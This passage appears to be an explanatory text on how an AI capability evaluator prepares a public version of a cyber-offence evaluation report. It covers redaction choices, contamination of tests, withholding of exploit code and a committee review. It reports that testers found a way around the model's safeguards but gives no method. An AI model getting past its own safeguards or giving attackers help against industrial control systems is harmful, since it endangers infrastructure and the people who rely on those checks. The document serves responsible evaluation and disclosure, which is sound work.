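In the dispute over bird flu, the reviewers disagreed about whether the details would immediately enable an attack, which is also the right question to ask about elicitation and attack steps. The reviewers also had to consider how to get the details to flu laboratories all over the world. An AI evaluator may need to reach only a developer, a regulator and a few other evaluators, so controlled access should be much easier to arrange.

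Contamination has no real equivalent in any of these fields. Publishing a test can make it useless for later evaluations, whereas publishing a map does not change the coastline. School examiners also face contamination, but they can write a new exam every year, while a realistic cyber exercise may take weeks to build.

Finally, publishing a score can reveal that a capability is possible, as the bombing of Hiroshima showed physicists everywhere that an atomic bomb would work. Auto-GPT shows that this happens with AI. Redaction cannot prevent it unless the evaluator also withholds the conclusion. If the model is about to be released, withholding the conclusion would gain little time, because users would soon find out what the model can do. The case for withholding it is stronger when a result reveals a kind of misuse that nobody has thought of, and the Forum allows even a high-level finding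 to stay private in that case.

### The finished public version

The invented evaluator can now publish. Assume that the developer has accepted separate scores for industrial control systems and network intrusion, so the outside reviewer no longer needs to object to a combined figure. Assume too that the evaluator ran the 60 tasks with the model's safeguards switched off and tested the safeguards separately. The public version opens with its conclusion:

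*The model solved 37 of 60 computer-security tasks with software tools that we built, and 22 without them. We judge that it could give a skilled attacker meaningful help against industrial control systems, meaning help to complete an attack step that the attacker could not complete with ordinary tools. Our confidence is limited. The model solved three of four such tasks, and we did not test how people perform with and without it. We decided before the test that fewer than two successes would not support this conclusion.*

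The score table follows, unchanged from the full version. The rest differs as shown here.

| Item | Full version | Public version | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | 37 of 60 | The same, with a range of 48 to 74 per cent | Readers need to see the uncertainty |
| Industrial control score | 3 of 4 | The same, with a warning about the small number | One different result would move it by 25 points |
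| Results by make of controller | All four makes | Omitted; each maker receives its own result | They would show attackers which makes to try |
| Routine tasks | All 36 | Four in full, the others described | Publishing them all would spoil later tests |
| Attack tasks | All 24 | One redacted example from each of the three categories | The steps would help attackers, and later tests need the tasks |
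| The evaluator's tools | Complete code | Type of tool, hours of work and effect on the score | The code would work against many targets; the evaluator also has a commercial interest, which the label admits |
| Transcripts | All | Those of the four published tasks, with one error message removed | The rest contain hidden tasks or attack steps; the message would identify the flawed product |
| Way around the safeguards | Complete method | A statement that one exists and whether the developer has closed it | The method would let users misuse the model |
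| Products tested | Six names | The number six, with names to follow after the repair | A list of six would make the flaw easy to find |
| Unrepaired flaw | Description of 900 words | A label, a hash and the dates for release | The manufacturer has not repaired it |
| Working code for the flaw | Included | Never published | The description will be enough to check the finding |
| Details of the model's training | Included where relevant | Omitted and labelled as the developer's trade secrets | Competitors could use them, and no conclusion depends on them |
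| Outside review | None | The reviewer's signed statement | Readers cannot compare the two versions themselves |

The evaluator departs from the Forum on one point. The Forum would not disclose a weakness in a named model until the developer had fixed it, but the evaluator does so here because customers and regulators should know that the safeguards failed at least once. The model is unreleased, so outsiders cannot yet use the weakness and the developer has time to fix it.

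Before release, the evaluator refers any disputed cut to a small committee, as proposed in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert. The committee also applies a limit on what developers may remove. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested this limit for outside assessments. A developer may remove sensitive or confidential facts, but it may not remove a finding because it is unfavourable, so the evaluator still publishes the result of three successes out of four.
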